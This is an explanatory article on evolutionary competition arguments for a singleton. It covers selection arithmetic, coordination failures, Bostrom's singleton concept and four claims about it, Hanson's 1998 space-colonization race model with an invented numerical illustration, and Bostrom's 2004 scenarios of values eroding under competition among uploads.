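# Evolutionary competition arguments for a singleton in the long-run future

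## Selection, coordination failure and the idea of a singleton

Evolutionary competition arguments for a singleton run roughly as follows. Over the long run, whatever multiplies or gains resources fastest comes to make up more and more of the world. It need not be anything people value, so unrestrained competition may slowly eliminate leisure, art, friendship and perhaps consciousness. No competitor can stop this alone, because any that holds back loses ground to those that don't. Only a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, could change the terms of competition for everyone at once.

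In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson gave the argument a mechanism by modeling a race to settle space, but he recommended no remedy. Bostrom argued for a singleton in 2004. In 2014, the essayist Scott Alexander wrote about "multipolar traps", in which each competitor must sacrifice something they all value or lose to those who do. All three build on older theories of biological selection and of why groups fail to cooperate.

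### Selection and its arithmetic

Selection is the process by which types that multiply or gain resources faster come to make up more of the whole. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but anything that meets these conditions can evolve, and the resemblance can come through culture as well as genes. Selection also doesn't require scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will gain in share although it takes nothing from the other.

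Economists applied the idea to firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, treated the economy as a filter that works whether or not anyone is trying to maximize profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his claim that profitable firms survive, loss-making firms disappear, and the reasoning behind their success is irrelevant. Firms do not have offspring, but a firm that keeps its habits as it expands can be treated mathematically like a strain of bacteria. Some scholars also read the history of states this way. Europe had over 1,000 independent polities around the years 900 to 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century, a decline that *Millennium of European State Formation*, a discussion of Charles Tilly's work, describes as Darwinian. Scholars still dispute how much of the decline war explains.

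The most important population for the long-run argument is uploads, which do not exist yet. An upload is a human mind scanned and run as software, so it could be copied at will. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a copy would need no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days or less.

There is less evidence for selection on units other than individual organisms. Lewontin remarked in 1970 that biologists had a great deal of theory about such selection and almost no direct verification. Firms and states also imitate their rivals, merge and reform themselves, which makes the inheritance that selection depends on less clear-cut.

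Where the conditions do hold, the arithmetic is simple. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* gives the textbook version for two types that breed true. Let *p* be the faster type's share of the population and *q* the slower type's, so that *p* + *q* = 1, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the average number of offspring that each leaves. Every generation multiplies the ratio *p*/*q* by *w*₁/*w*₂, so after *t* generations

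*p*ₜ/*q*ₜ = (*p*₀/*q*₀) × (*w*₁/*w*₂)ᵗ

A type that starts at 1% of the population and multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest reaches half the population after about 462 generations and 99% after about 924. The ratio of this type to the rest starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. The type reaches half the population when the ratio is 1, which requires 1.01ᵗ = 99, and 99% when the ratio is 99, which requires 1.01ᵗ = 99² = 9,801.

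The type spreads slowly at first. After 100 generations it still makes up less than 3% of the population, and it takes about 241 generations to reach 10%. It then goes from 10% to 90% in roughly 440 more. The biologist Haldane (1924) found this slow, fast, slow pattern in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, and calculated that a type with an advantage of one in a thousand takes 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99%. For small advantages, making the advantage ten times larger cuts the time to about a tenth.

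The formula depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. If the slower type doubles every generation and the faster one multiplies by 2.02, the result is the same, and the slower type keeps increasing in number while its share falls to one part in a hundred. Time in the formula is counted in generations, so 924 generations take about 23,000 years if each lasts 25 years, but only two and a half years if each lasts a day. Selection already happens that fast in nature when the advantage is large. LibreTexts describes a macaque carrying an immunodeficiency virus that copies itself about once a day. A week after starting drug treatment, researchers detected no resistant mutants, but seven weeks later the resistant type had taken over completely.

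The weak point in applying this to the distant future is the assumption that fast multipliers keep a constant advantage. Lewontin describes a fungus, *Neurospora*, in which two kinds of defective nucleus can share a colony, each making up for an enzyme the other lacks. The two kinds coexist at a stable ratio. Anyone who expects fast multipliers to displace everything else must assume that they don't depend on the slow ones in this way.

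### Why fitter does not mean better

The formula does not measure worth. The Victorian biologist Huxley blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for this confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best", although what is fittest in nature depends on the conditions. In Bostrom's example, a plague kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that outcome good. In cancer, a more ordinary case, tumour cells outcompete the body's other cells and can kill the body in the process. Haldane noticed that selection need not even benefit the species as a whole. When it only makes members better at competing with each other for food or mates, the population may shrink or die out.

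The fitness function is the rule that determines which types multiply fastest. It is set partly by nature and partly by social institutions, and changing the conditions changes which types do best. Lewontin reports a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues in which two kinds of RNA molecule each doubled every minute in an ordinary mixture. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original kind took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. They had given the mutant a large advantage by changing only its environment. Bostrom notes that laws, taxes and customs have a similar effect on people and organizations because they determine the drawbacks of each choice. A society could therefore, in principle, steer selection.

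### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

Steering takes cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma is a standard game-theory model of how cooperation fails. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), police hold two robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

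The payoffs rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to confess alone, *R* is the reward for joint silence, *P* is the punishment for joint confession, and *S* is the "sucker" payoff for staying silent alone. Any situation with this ranking creates the same dilemma, whether or not it involves crime.

The commons problem is similar but involves many parties. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. As an invented example, suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture, an extra animal earns its owner 1, and the overgrazing it causes costs the group 2, or 0.2 each. Adding the animal puts its owner 0.8 ahead, whatever the other nine do. If all ten add one, each earns 1 but loses 2 to overgrazing, a net loss of 1.

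The tragedy of the commons matches the prisoner's dilemma only loosely, and the differences affect the remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the herdsmen's total benefit peaks well before everyone abstains, since an empty pasture benefits no one. They therefore need a limit on grazing, not a ban. The temptation to cheat also grows as others hold back, because their restraint leaves better grass for anyone who cheats.

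Selection can produce the same result that prisoners and herdsmen reach by reasoning. If players meet once, at random, and those who earn more leave more copies of themselves, defectors will spread even if nobody calculates a payoff. Hardin saw a version of this in appeals to conscience, since voluntary taxes would favour people without one.

An enforcer can remove the trap by changing the payoffs. If it fines a herdsman 1 for each extra animal, adding one loses him 0.2 instead of gaining him 0.8. Hardin's everyday example is downtown parking. If all shoppers park for as long as they like, spaces run out. Cities therefore use meters for short stays and fines for long ones, so keeping a space gets steadily more expensive. People can sensibly vote for such arrangements, which Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", even if they dislike paying.

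But the enforcer has to reach everyone. If the fine can't reach one herdsman, he keeps adding animals, which eat the grass the other nine leave by holding back. Over the seasons his herd outgrows the others, so the coordination failure becomes a case of selection.

Coordination failures can sometimes be solved without an enforcer over all parties. Players who expect to meet again can punish cheating later, which sometimes makes cooperation worthwhile even for the selfish. Hardin thought that private property could protect a pasture, but not air or flowing water, which nobody can readily fence. An enforcer is most appealing where neither solution works because there are many competitors, cheats are hard to punish and the resource is hard to divide.

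### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. In the parking example, a singleton would be a city with no suburbs to escape to and no rival council that could abolish the meters.

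A singleton must have no independent powers within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to affect it. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers many forms of government, including a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would also be a singleton if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. It might only enforce a few background rules that people would barely notice in daily life. The 2004 essay adds a stable alliance of leading powers. A singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does now.

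The oddest candidate is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose a code requires its followers to favour one another over outsiders, and followers can tell who complies. Once enough people have adopted it, joining may be in everyone else's interest, and the code could become universal. If it were also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across all of society, Bostrom would count it as a singleton, even though nobody would be in charge.

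The concept of a singleton is much wider than world government, which is one kind of singleton: an institution with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere people or their successors live. Bostrom groups the kinds together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, and a species with that ability may develop very differently from one without it. This breadth makes the concept useful but easy to misapply. Bostrom accepts convergence on shared values as another possible route to a singleton, but evidence of that convergence is not evidence that a world state is coming. Similarly, the rigidity of large bureaucracies may be an objection to a world state but not to a singleton based on a shared moral code.

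### Four claims about singletons

Writers on this subject make four different claims, and support for one often does nothing for the others.

One claim is that a singleton is possible, or even likely. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. Bostrom judges it "more likely true than not", partly because human organization has grown in scale from bands to nation states and international bodies. This is a forecast, so it could be correct even if the resulting singleton were a catastrophe.

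Another claim is that a singleton would be sufficient to stop the erosion of value. The definition requires a singleton to have power but not any particular purpose. A world dictatorship with no interest in art or friendship would qualify, and might eliminate them sooner than competition would. The claim must therefore be about a singleton that wants to protect what people value, knows how to do it, and keeps wanting to for as long as the danger lasts.

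A stronger claim is that a singleton is necessary, meaning that nothing else would work. Bostrom defends this claim in the 2004 essay on the condition that unchecked evolution would lead to a terrible outcome, which he does not claim to know. Even if a singleton would work, the claim fails if valued ways of life can survive competition with faster-growing rivals, or if a looser arrangement can restrain competition well enough.

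The last claim is that a singleton would be desirable even after counting its own dangers. Bostrom calls the choice of what to promote now "a separate question", and warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Even if a singleton were the only way to prevent harmful evolutionary outcomes, it might be worse than those outcomes. Someone could also reject the evolutionary argument and still want a singleton to prevent a ruinous arms race.

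## Hanson's 1998 model of a space colonization race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) tries to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. It makes none of the four claims above, but one step in its argument matters to the debate about singletons. Hanson shows that, under certain conditions, the settlers at the edge of an expanding civilization will eventually put all their resources into moving outward, whatever their ancestors wanted.

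### Why the sky looks untouched

Before Hanson, most thinking about how aliens might behave came from astronomers, who disagreed. Some expected life to fill every available niche, so any aliens should have arrived by now. Others expected growth to stop. Michael Papagiannis argued that the huge distances between stars would weed out civilizations bent on material growth and leave "stable, highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that violent societies would destroy themselves before they could spread far. Both arguments concern selection among whole civilizations. Hanson looked at selection among the colonies of a single civilization as it spreads, and reached a very different conclusion.

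Hanson was most puzzled by how much energy and matter goes unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Vast clouds of gas and dust seem never to have been mined, and physicists can explain how stars behave without supposing that anyone has altered them.

The simplest explanation for the lack of visible colonization is that no colonists ever came. Hanson argues for this in a companion essay, *The Great Filter* (1998), because colonists would fill nearly every niche and visibly change what they settled. In the colonization paper, he explores the opposite possibility, that colonists passed through long ago and left behind what we see today.

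### What the model assumes

In the model, space is nearly empty except for "oases" with usable resources, such as star systems. A probe, or "seed", lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds toward oases farther out. Nothing travels faster than light.

Selection needs variation, so colonists' values must differ or be able to change. Colonies must also be free to act on their values. If a home government could dictate when every colony launched and how much it spent, different strategies would never compete. Finally, the wave of settlement must travel long enough for the fastest strategies to take over its front before it meets a wave from elsewhere.

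The model's most important assumption for the singleton debate is that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so whoever lands first gets the oasis. Hanson defends this by arguing that it is hard to see how anyone could police seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Unsettled space is therefore a commons like Hardin's pasture, but a harsher one, because a colonist who holds back loses the whole oasis, while a herdsman who does so still finds some grass the next day.

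Other assumptions mainly simplify the mathematics. Technology has stopped improving, all oases are alike, and seeds fly much farther than the gap between neighbouring oases. A seed must choose its target without being sure which oases are free, and if it chooses wrongly it is too weak to try another. Colonists care about average results, not risk, which is reasonable if many copies of the same strategy operate in widely separated places. Later in the paper Hanson lets oases differ, and most of the results still hold.

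### Why speed wins at the frontier

The central quantity is *G*, the number of live seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the place and time of the next settlement:

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the length of a hop, the distance a seed travels from launch to landing.
- *T* is the time between generations, from one landing to the next.
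- *v* is the seed's speed. The flight takes *x*/*v*, so *T* − *x*/*v* is the time left for the colony to grow before it launches. (Hanson counts the time a seed needs to stop as part of this stay.)
- *R* is the resources that a colony has built up after growing for that long, minus the fixed cost of a launch facility.
- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed.
- *A* is mortality, the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the hop on average. Dust grains, cosmic rays and internal failures destroy the rest, so *A* rises with distance.

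Dividing *R* by *C* gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by *A* gives the number that arrive. *C* and *A* also depend on the seeds' speed and "hardness", or how well they withstand collisions.

A lineage that moves a distance *x* every *T* years has an average speed of *x*/*T*. Suppose the colonies at the front have *G* = 2, so each leaves two successors. A variant lineage could launch a little sooner, or send its seeds a little farther, and still average more than one successor per colony. It would reach the empty oases first and multiply there, replacing the original colonies at the front. A faster variant could then replace it in turn, until no lineage could go any faster without *G* dropping below 1 and the lineage dying out. The colonists at a stable front must therefore follow the strategy that makes *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

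At the frontier, a lineage's fitness therefore depends only on its average speed. Extra descendants or wealth help only if the lineage can trade them for speed. Hanson does not need to assume that anyone wants to race, because if even a few lineages happen to put speed first, their descendants will eventually make up the whole front.

Biologists have seen something similar at the edges of spreading animal populations. According to *Living on the Edge*, a review of biological invasions, cane toads evolved longer limbs and greater endurance, which raised their invasion speed fourfold. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, tested the effect by letting bean beetles spread through uniform experimental landscapes for ten generations. Populations in which the strongest dispersers could gather and breed at the front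 spread 8.9% farther than those in which the researchers prevented this. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly less direct, according to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*. The parallel with colonists is also loose, because part of the effect in animals comes from fast dispersers mating with one another. But the experiments support the basic idea that an expanding front changes the population that forms it.

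### An illustration with numbers

Hanson leaves the growth and mortality functions general. The following numbers are an invented illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Let a colony's resources be *R* = *s*²⁰, where *s* is the length of its stay in centuries, and let each seed take 1 unit of resources to launch. A colony can then launch one seed after a century or about a million after two. Let mortality be *A* = *e*ˣ, with *x* in light-years, so that about 63% of the surviving seeds die in each light-year of flight. Seeds fly at half the speed of light.

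The condition *G* = 1 means that *s*²⁰ = *e*ˣ, so the longest sustainable hop is *x* = 20 ln *s*. Flight speed is fixed, so the fastest strategy covers the most distance per century of waiting, which means it maximizes 20 ln *s* / *s*. This ratio peaks at *s* = *e* centuries, or about 272 years. By then the colony can launch about 485 million seeds on a hop of 20 light-years, and on average one survives. With 40 years of flight, each generation takes about 312 years, and the wave advances at about 6.41% of the speed of light.

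The colony leaves after 272 years because its growth is slowing. Early on, each additional year of growth adds more to the longest hop it can make than the average year so far, so waiting raises the average. By year 272, another year adds about 0.074 light-years, which equals the average for the whole stay, and waiting longer would lower that average.

Suppose that some colonists keep half their resources for living and spend the other half on seeds. They must satisfy ½*s*²⁰ = *e*ˣ. Their best hop is still 20 light-years, but they need about 281 years to prepare for it instead of 272. The delay is only about nine years because a colony growing this fast doubles its resources in under ten years. Their wave moves at about 0.0622*c*.

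| Strategy | Stay at each oasis | Hop | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything, leave early | 200 years | 13.9 light-years | 0.0609*c* |
| Spend everything, leave at the best time | 272 years | 20 light-years | 0.0641*c* |
| Spend everything, leave late | 400 years | 27.7 light-years | 0.0609*c* |
| Keep half for living | 281 years | 20 light-years | 0.0622*c* |
| Keep 99% for living | 342 years | 20 light-years | 0.0523*c* |

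The colonists who keep half lose only 3% of their speed, but they fall about 1.9 light-years further behind the front every thousand years. After about 10,500 years they are a full hop behind, and by the time the front has crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, they are nearly 3,000 light-years back. They aren't poor, and they can go on settling new oases as long as they find free ones, but the colonists at the front get first pick of everything.

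Small differences can add up in this illustration because crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 20 takes 5,000 generations. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that Hanson's model relies on short hops and hence many generations. If a civilization could instead send probes directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

### Hard seeds, patient investors and hurried stragglers

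Several of Hanson's results follow from the condition that *G* equals 1 at the front. The most basic is that on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another, even though colonies grow enormously before launching them.

Losses on this scale make hardness extremely valuable. If the chance of destruction is the same for every light-year, a seed that is twice as hard is as likely to survive a trip as a plain seed is to survive one half as long. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive, one in a million of the harder seeds would. Hanson concludes that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard. In the illustration, colonists would spend up to 22,000 times as many resources on each seed to make it twice as hard.

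Far from its origin, the colonization process may settle into a travelling wave, a pattern that keeps its shape as it moves outward. Hanson finds that colonists in such a wave are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with it. With the numbers in his illustration, a seed that lands at the same spot a century later is worth less than a thousandth as much to colonists at the front. A seed that lands a century later but 6.4 light-years farther out is worth exactly as much, because the wave has moved the same distance. These colonists could plan millions of years ahead but would see no point in improving the place where they live.

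Chance delays make some seeds fall behind. Hanson was especially interested in what these stragglers would do, since most of the settled universe will eventually be far behind the front. Each generation on average drops further back, stays longer at its oasis and leaves more descendants. As free oases become scarce, colonists put more resources into finding them and try poorer kinds. But they won't tolerate growth below a certain rate, and if launching seeds has reduced growth at home, those who stayed behind want to leave as soon as possible and hurry after the wave instead of building lasting civilizations.

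Stragglers behave this way because Hanson assumes that they keep the preferences of their frontier ancestors. This is a large assumption, because once the front has moved on, selection may reward something different, such as making good use of what is left. Hanson lists drifting preferences as a topic for future research. Without this assumption, the model explains what happens at the front but not how people live in the much larger region behind it.

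### What the fire burns

Hanson compares the colonization wave to a wildfire in the cosmic commons, the resources of space that nobody yet owns. The fire turns the easy kindling to charcoal and ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, and a few saplings survive.

The kindling is whatever lets a newly landed seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. *Burning Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1999), a mailing-list message, gives comets and asteroids as an example. If seeds grew faster in comets, the wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit. Collecting most of a star's light or dismantling the star for its mass would be a huge engineering project, and a colony that stopped to do it would fall behind. The stars and large planets therefore remain. Hanson explained that the main problem with resources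 behind the front is that they don't help a colony get ahead of it, not that they have been used up.

The image therefore doesn't mean that everything burns. In *Re: Possible solution to Fermi's Paradox?*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1999) imagined a probe tearing apart planets and asteroids to build an electromagnetic launcher billions of miles long, but pointed out that the star and the big planets would remain. Later writers disagree about how much such a race would consume, and the 1998 model gives no figure.

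The sapling in the metaphor stands for a place like our solar system. As oases fill up, a seed's chance of finding a free one drops, until it is too small to make launching worthwhile. Some oases therefore stay empty, but these exceptions need not be common, and Hanson calls the untouched sapling rare.

Finney doubted that the leftovers would stay unused, because a second wave of settlers could specialize in living off whatever the first had passed over. Hanson agreed that there might also be a third and a fourth wave. In another message, Hanson (1998) accepted that "squatters" would plausibly follow the pioneers, and said that the model didn't cover them. The paper addresses the problem only in part. A second wave that starts from the same place at 79% of the first wave's speed reaches about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson thought the predictions might hold for waves substantially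 slower than that, but that faster ones needed a more complex analysis.

In the illustration, the colonists who keep half their resources travel at 97% of the speed of the front, so they could reach about 91% of the volume that the racers have reached. The best resources would be gone, but starlight and large planets might support them for billions of years. Hanson's model excludes slower ways of life from the front but doesn't determine whether they could flourish behind it.

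The wildfire model has become less convincing as an explanation of the empty sky. It implies that a wall of colonization should be visible at some distance, along with wrecked seeds, abandoned launchers and a shortage of resources that support fast growth. A region can also be empty for other reasons. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), settlers can cross the whole galaxy and still leave many worlds empty, because settlements die out and others do not always replace them. Hanson has also moved to another explanation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites the 1998 paper for the way colonists stop, grow and launch again, but assumes that expanding civilizations clearly change how their territory looks. It proposes that we see none because they spread so fast that anyone able to see them would probably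 already have met them. The argument about selection at the frontier is unaffected, since it would apply to our own descendants even if no aliens exist.

### Wei Dai's question about borders

Hanson announced the paper on the mailing list on 17 March 1998. Within days, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether colonists could enforce property rights after all.

Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could act as the enforcers. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, answered that property rights could only slow the colonization wave, because it already moves as fast as possible without them. A slower wave lets cheats get ahead of it. Hanson called them "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before its land was legally open. The effort needed to catch sooners rises roughly exponentially with their lead, and by the time anyone detects them, they have already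 launched new seeds.

Dai then proposed treating the descendants of violators as outcasts and attacking them wherever they turned up. Hanson replied that this would mean shunning every probe that couldn't prove its ancestry. Sooners who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care.

Dai's best point was that if colonists with a common ancestry held large stretches of the front, violations might occur only where two such regions met. Hanson granted that this could make enforcement easier inside a region, but thought colonists in each region would still fear falling behind neighbouring regions. Dai (1998) asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders, so that each region would concentrate its resources there and its interior might remain relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find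 out.

To extend the earlier illustration, suppose two regions advance side by side into empty space, one racing at 0.0641*c* and the other keeping half its resources and moving at 0.0622*c*. Once the racers are ahead, they can spread sideways across their neighbours' path at √(0.0641² − 0.0622²)*c*, or about 0.0155*c*. If the slower region is 1,000 light-years wide and has racers on one side, it loses its entire frontier in about 64,000 years. By then it has advanced about 4,000 light-years, and it still has the wedge of space it settled along the way.

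On these numbers, each of them is partly right. A region that holds back is cut off from new territory, as Hanson feared, and faster than you would expect from a 3% difference in speed. But its interior is safe if it can defend its existing territory. Hanson's model can't show whether it can, because the model gives each oasis to the first arrival and ignores differences in the resources needed for defence.

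Dai also asked how the model would change if property rights were enforced, and thought perfect enforcement would make things simple because the colonists could divide up space before leaving home and then each settle their share at their own pace. Hanson hadn't modelled that case. He preferred the case without property rights because selection alone is enough to predict how colonists behave in it, whereas under property rights their behaviour depends on what they want, which he did not know how to predict.

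### What Hanson left open

Hanson left out property rights partly for methodological reasons. The paper's conclusion lists them and "other forms of coordination among colonies" as subjects for later work. The paper shows what happens without coordination, but does not show that coordination must fail.

Hanson also doesn't call the outcome bad. He doesn't estimate how much the colonists enjoy their lives or discuss whether they are conscious. Colonists who love building launchers would do as well at the front as joyless machines that build them equally fast. The model becomes a warning only with the added premise that the fastest strategies leave out things worth having. The table suggests why that might be true, since anything that takes resources away from seeds slows colonists somewhat, but how much of value would survive depends on facts about minds and technology that the model doesn't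 include.

Hanson's 1998 paper does not use the word "singleton" or propose a world government. Bostrom later drew on its model when discussing what a singleton might prevent. Hanson (2008) returned to the subject and wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Other members of the mailing list argued that intelligent and compassionate beings would surely avoid such a wasteful race. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, replied that avoiding it depended on the ability to coordinate and make commitments, not on intelligence or compassion. Firms that try to keep prices high together are intelligent, but they face a prisoner's dilemma and lack this ability. He thought a single colonizing agency could assign property rights and take its time. But if a few colonists got out ahead of it, the agency could do little to stop or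 punish them. It would need to project force farther and faster than colonists could reproduce and move, and Hanson found it hard to imagine a technology that could do this.

This is a serious difficulty for any singleton that hopes to govern space from a capital. It would have to gain control before the first sooners left, or put enforcement on board the probes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes the second approach. Every probe would carry a superintelligent machine with the power to stop its colony from racing, seizing others' resources or launching any probe without a copy of the same machine. Enforcers would then not have to catch up with colonists who had already left. However, a flaw shared by all the machines would put every colony at risk at once. The proposal also depends on nobody launching a probe before the rule takes effect.

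## The futures Bostrom warned of in 2004

Hanson's model shows how selection could take over an expanding frontier, but he did not say the result would be bad. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom describes two futures in which civilization grows richer and more complex while everything people value disappears.

Bostrom circulated a draft of the essay in May 2001 and published it in 2004 in Charles Tandy's anthology *Death and Anti-Death*. In it he thanks Hanson and Wei Dai for comments. Dai had questioned Hanson about property rights in space. The online version is a later revision that cites work up to 2009, so some of its wording may not appear in the first printing.

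Bostrom had already outlined the argument before the 2004 essay, in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He called sudden extinctions "bangs". In a "whimper", a name he took from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", a civilization of greatly enhanced beings arises, then evolves gradually and irreversibly until the things we value have vanished or amount to a tiny fraction of what was possible.

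Bostrom put the erosion of values by evolution first among the whimpers, and mentioned Hanson's colonization race as a related scenario. This erosion could take a very long time, but he thought near-term choices might decide whether it happens, because nobody may be able to stop it once it has begun. An appendix sets out the reasoning in eleven steps, which he called a "suggestive narrative" and not a proof.

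### The Panglossian view

The essay argues against an optimistic reading of history. Evolution has produced minds, language and reason, and culture and technology have since brought longer lives, greater wealth and more knowledge. On what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, this record gives us good reason to expect further evolution to go well too.

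One objection is that the record may be luck. Suppose that life arises on a million planets and dies out on 99.9% of them before observers evolve. The observers on the remaining 1,000 planets would all look back on unbroken progress from microbes to intelligent life, just as they would if life had succeeded on all million. We therefore can't infer from our history which kind of universe we live in, as long as there are enough planets for observers to arise somewhere in either case. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where life succeeded have observers to examine the evidence.

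In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) studied the timing of four transitions on the way to humans: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. However improbable they assumed the transitions were, the observed timings never became impossibly unlikely, because observers exist only where every transition happened in time. They estimated that such transitions would typically take longer than the Earth's lifetime.

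*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that no step was intrinsically improbable. It attributes humans' late appearance to the billions of years the Earth's surface took to become suitable for complex life. The paper doesn't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, so how much luck shaped our past remains an open question. *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009) challenges the optimists more radically by arguing that progress is an illusion.

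Bostrom relies mainly on a different objection, that the trend could still reverse even if the rise of intelligence was almost inevitable. Competition has already pushed people into ways of life they probably wouldn't have chosen. Assadi gives the example of agriculture in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win territory from hunter-gatherers, although early farmers were worse nourished and suffered more disease.

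Bostrom aims to replace Panglossian confidence about the future with agnosticism, so he only needs to describe bad outcomes that nobody can rule out as the default. He gives no probability for either of his scenarios, and says we have no strong reason to think that evolution left to itself would lead to them, or that it would not. He was somewhat bolder in his 2002 paper, where he said that this kind of whimper appeared to have a significant probability.

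### The Mindless Outsourcers

The first scenario begins when some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more, so competition favours standardization. If several standards survive, some modules may specialize in translating between them.

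In Bostrom's scenario, uploads can hire abilities instead of having them. They rent an arithmetic module to do their accounts and a language module to put their thoughts into words. Eventually they leave even personal decisions to an executive module that scans their goals and manages their assets. Nobody forces them to do this. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time those who outsource displace them.

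The scenario assumes that a mind works better when split into separate modules. Bostrom admits this may be wrong. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to match it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit could then be roughly the size of a human mind. As relevant background, he points to the economics of how firms decide which work to do themselves and which to buy in. But he sees no compelling reason to expect that human-type minds will remain the best design. They may be best only under the limits of biology, because biological brains can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of information with each other.

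The scenario becomes a catastrophe only if consciousness disappears. Bostrom argues for this possibility by analogy. A company or a state is more complex than a person, but most people assume it feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and value it only for what it does for people. On a smaller scale, a surgeon who removes the part of a brain that causes epilepsy doesn't wrong that part. If the future contains only single modules and vast colonies of them, it may contain nobody whose welfare matters.

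Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society. It could have more wealth and better technology than any society before it, but nobody would benefit because none of the machines would be conscious. Replacing humans with machines would not itself be the problem, since he thinks a mind on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons. Scott Alexander later imagined something similar in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex, with algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that sell only to one another. Such an economy could dig mines, build railways and perhaps reach other planets, all for no purpose.

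The analogy with companies is the weakest part of the argument. The members of a company exchange a few words at a time, while modules in a colony might be as closely connected as the regions of a single brain. Bostrom does not show that such a colony would be unconscious, and there is no agreed test that could settle it. If it were conscious, the future would contain strange minds instead of none, and we would have to decide how much to value them.

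As *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) points out, the scenario implies that human values are protected today partly because people can't yet hand over all their thinking to unconscious programs. Nobody chose this protection, and better technology could remove it.

### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Much of the meaning in human life arguably comes from things people enjoy for their own sake, such as jokes, love, games, art, friendship and raising children. Our taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom suggests that in a different economy, the fittest minds might do only dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

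In *If Uploads Come First*, which Bostrom cites, Hanson (1994) had explained how copying could rapidly change what minds value. Every copy needs hardware, and someone has to pay for it. Lenders would look for capable people who were willing to work for low wages and who valued life even when it was hard, since their copies would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, uploads would give up "frills" that didn't contribute enough to long-run productivity. Some leisure could survive, because selection would favour an hour's rest if it improved the next day's work enough to make up for the lost time.

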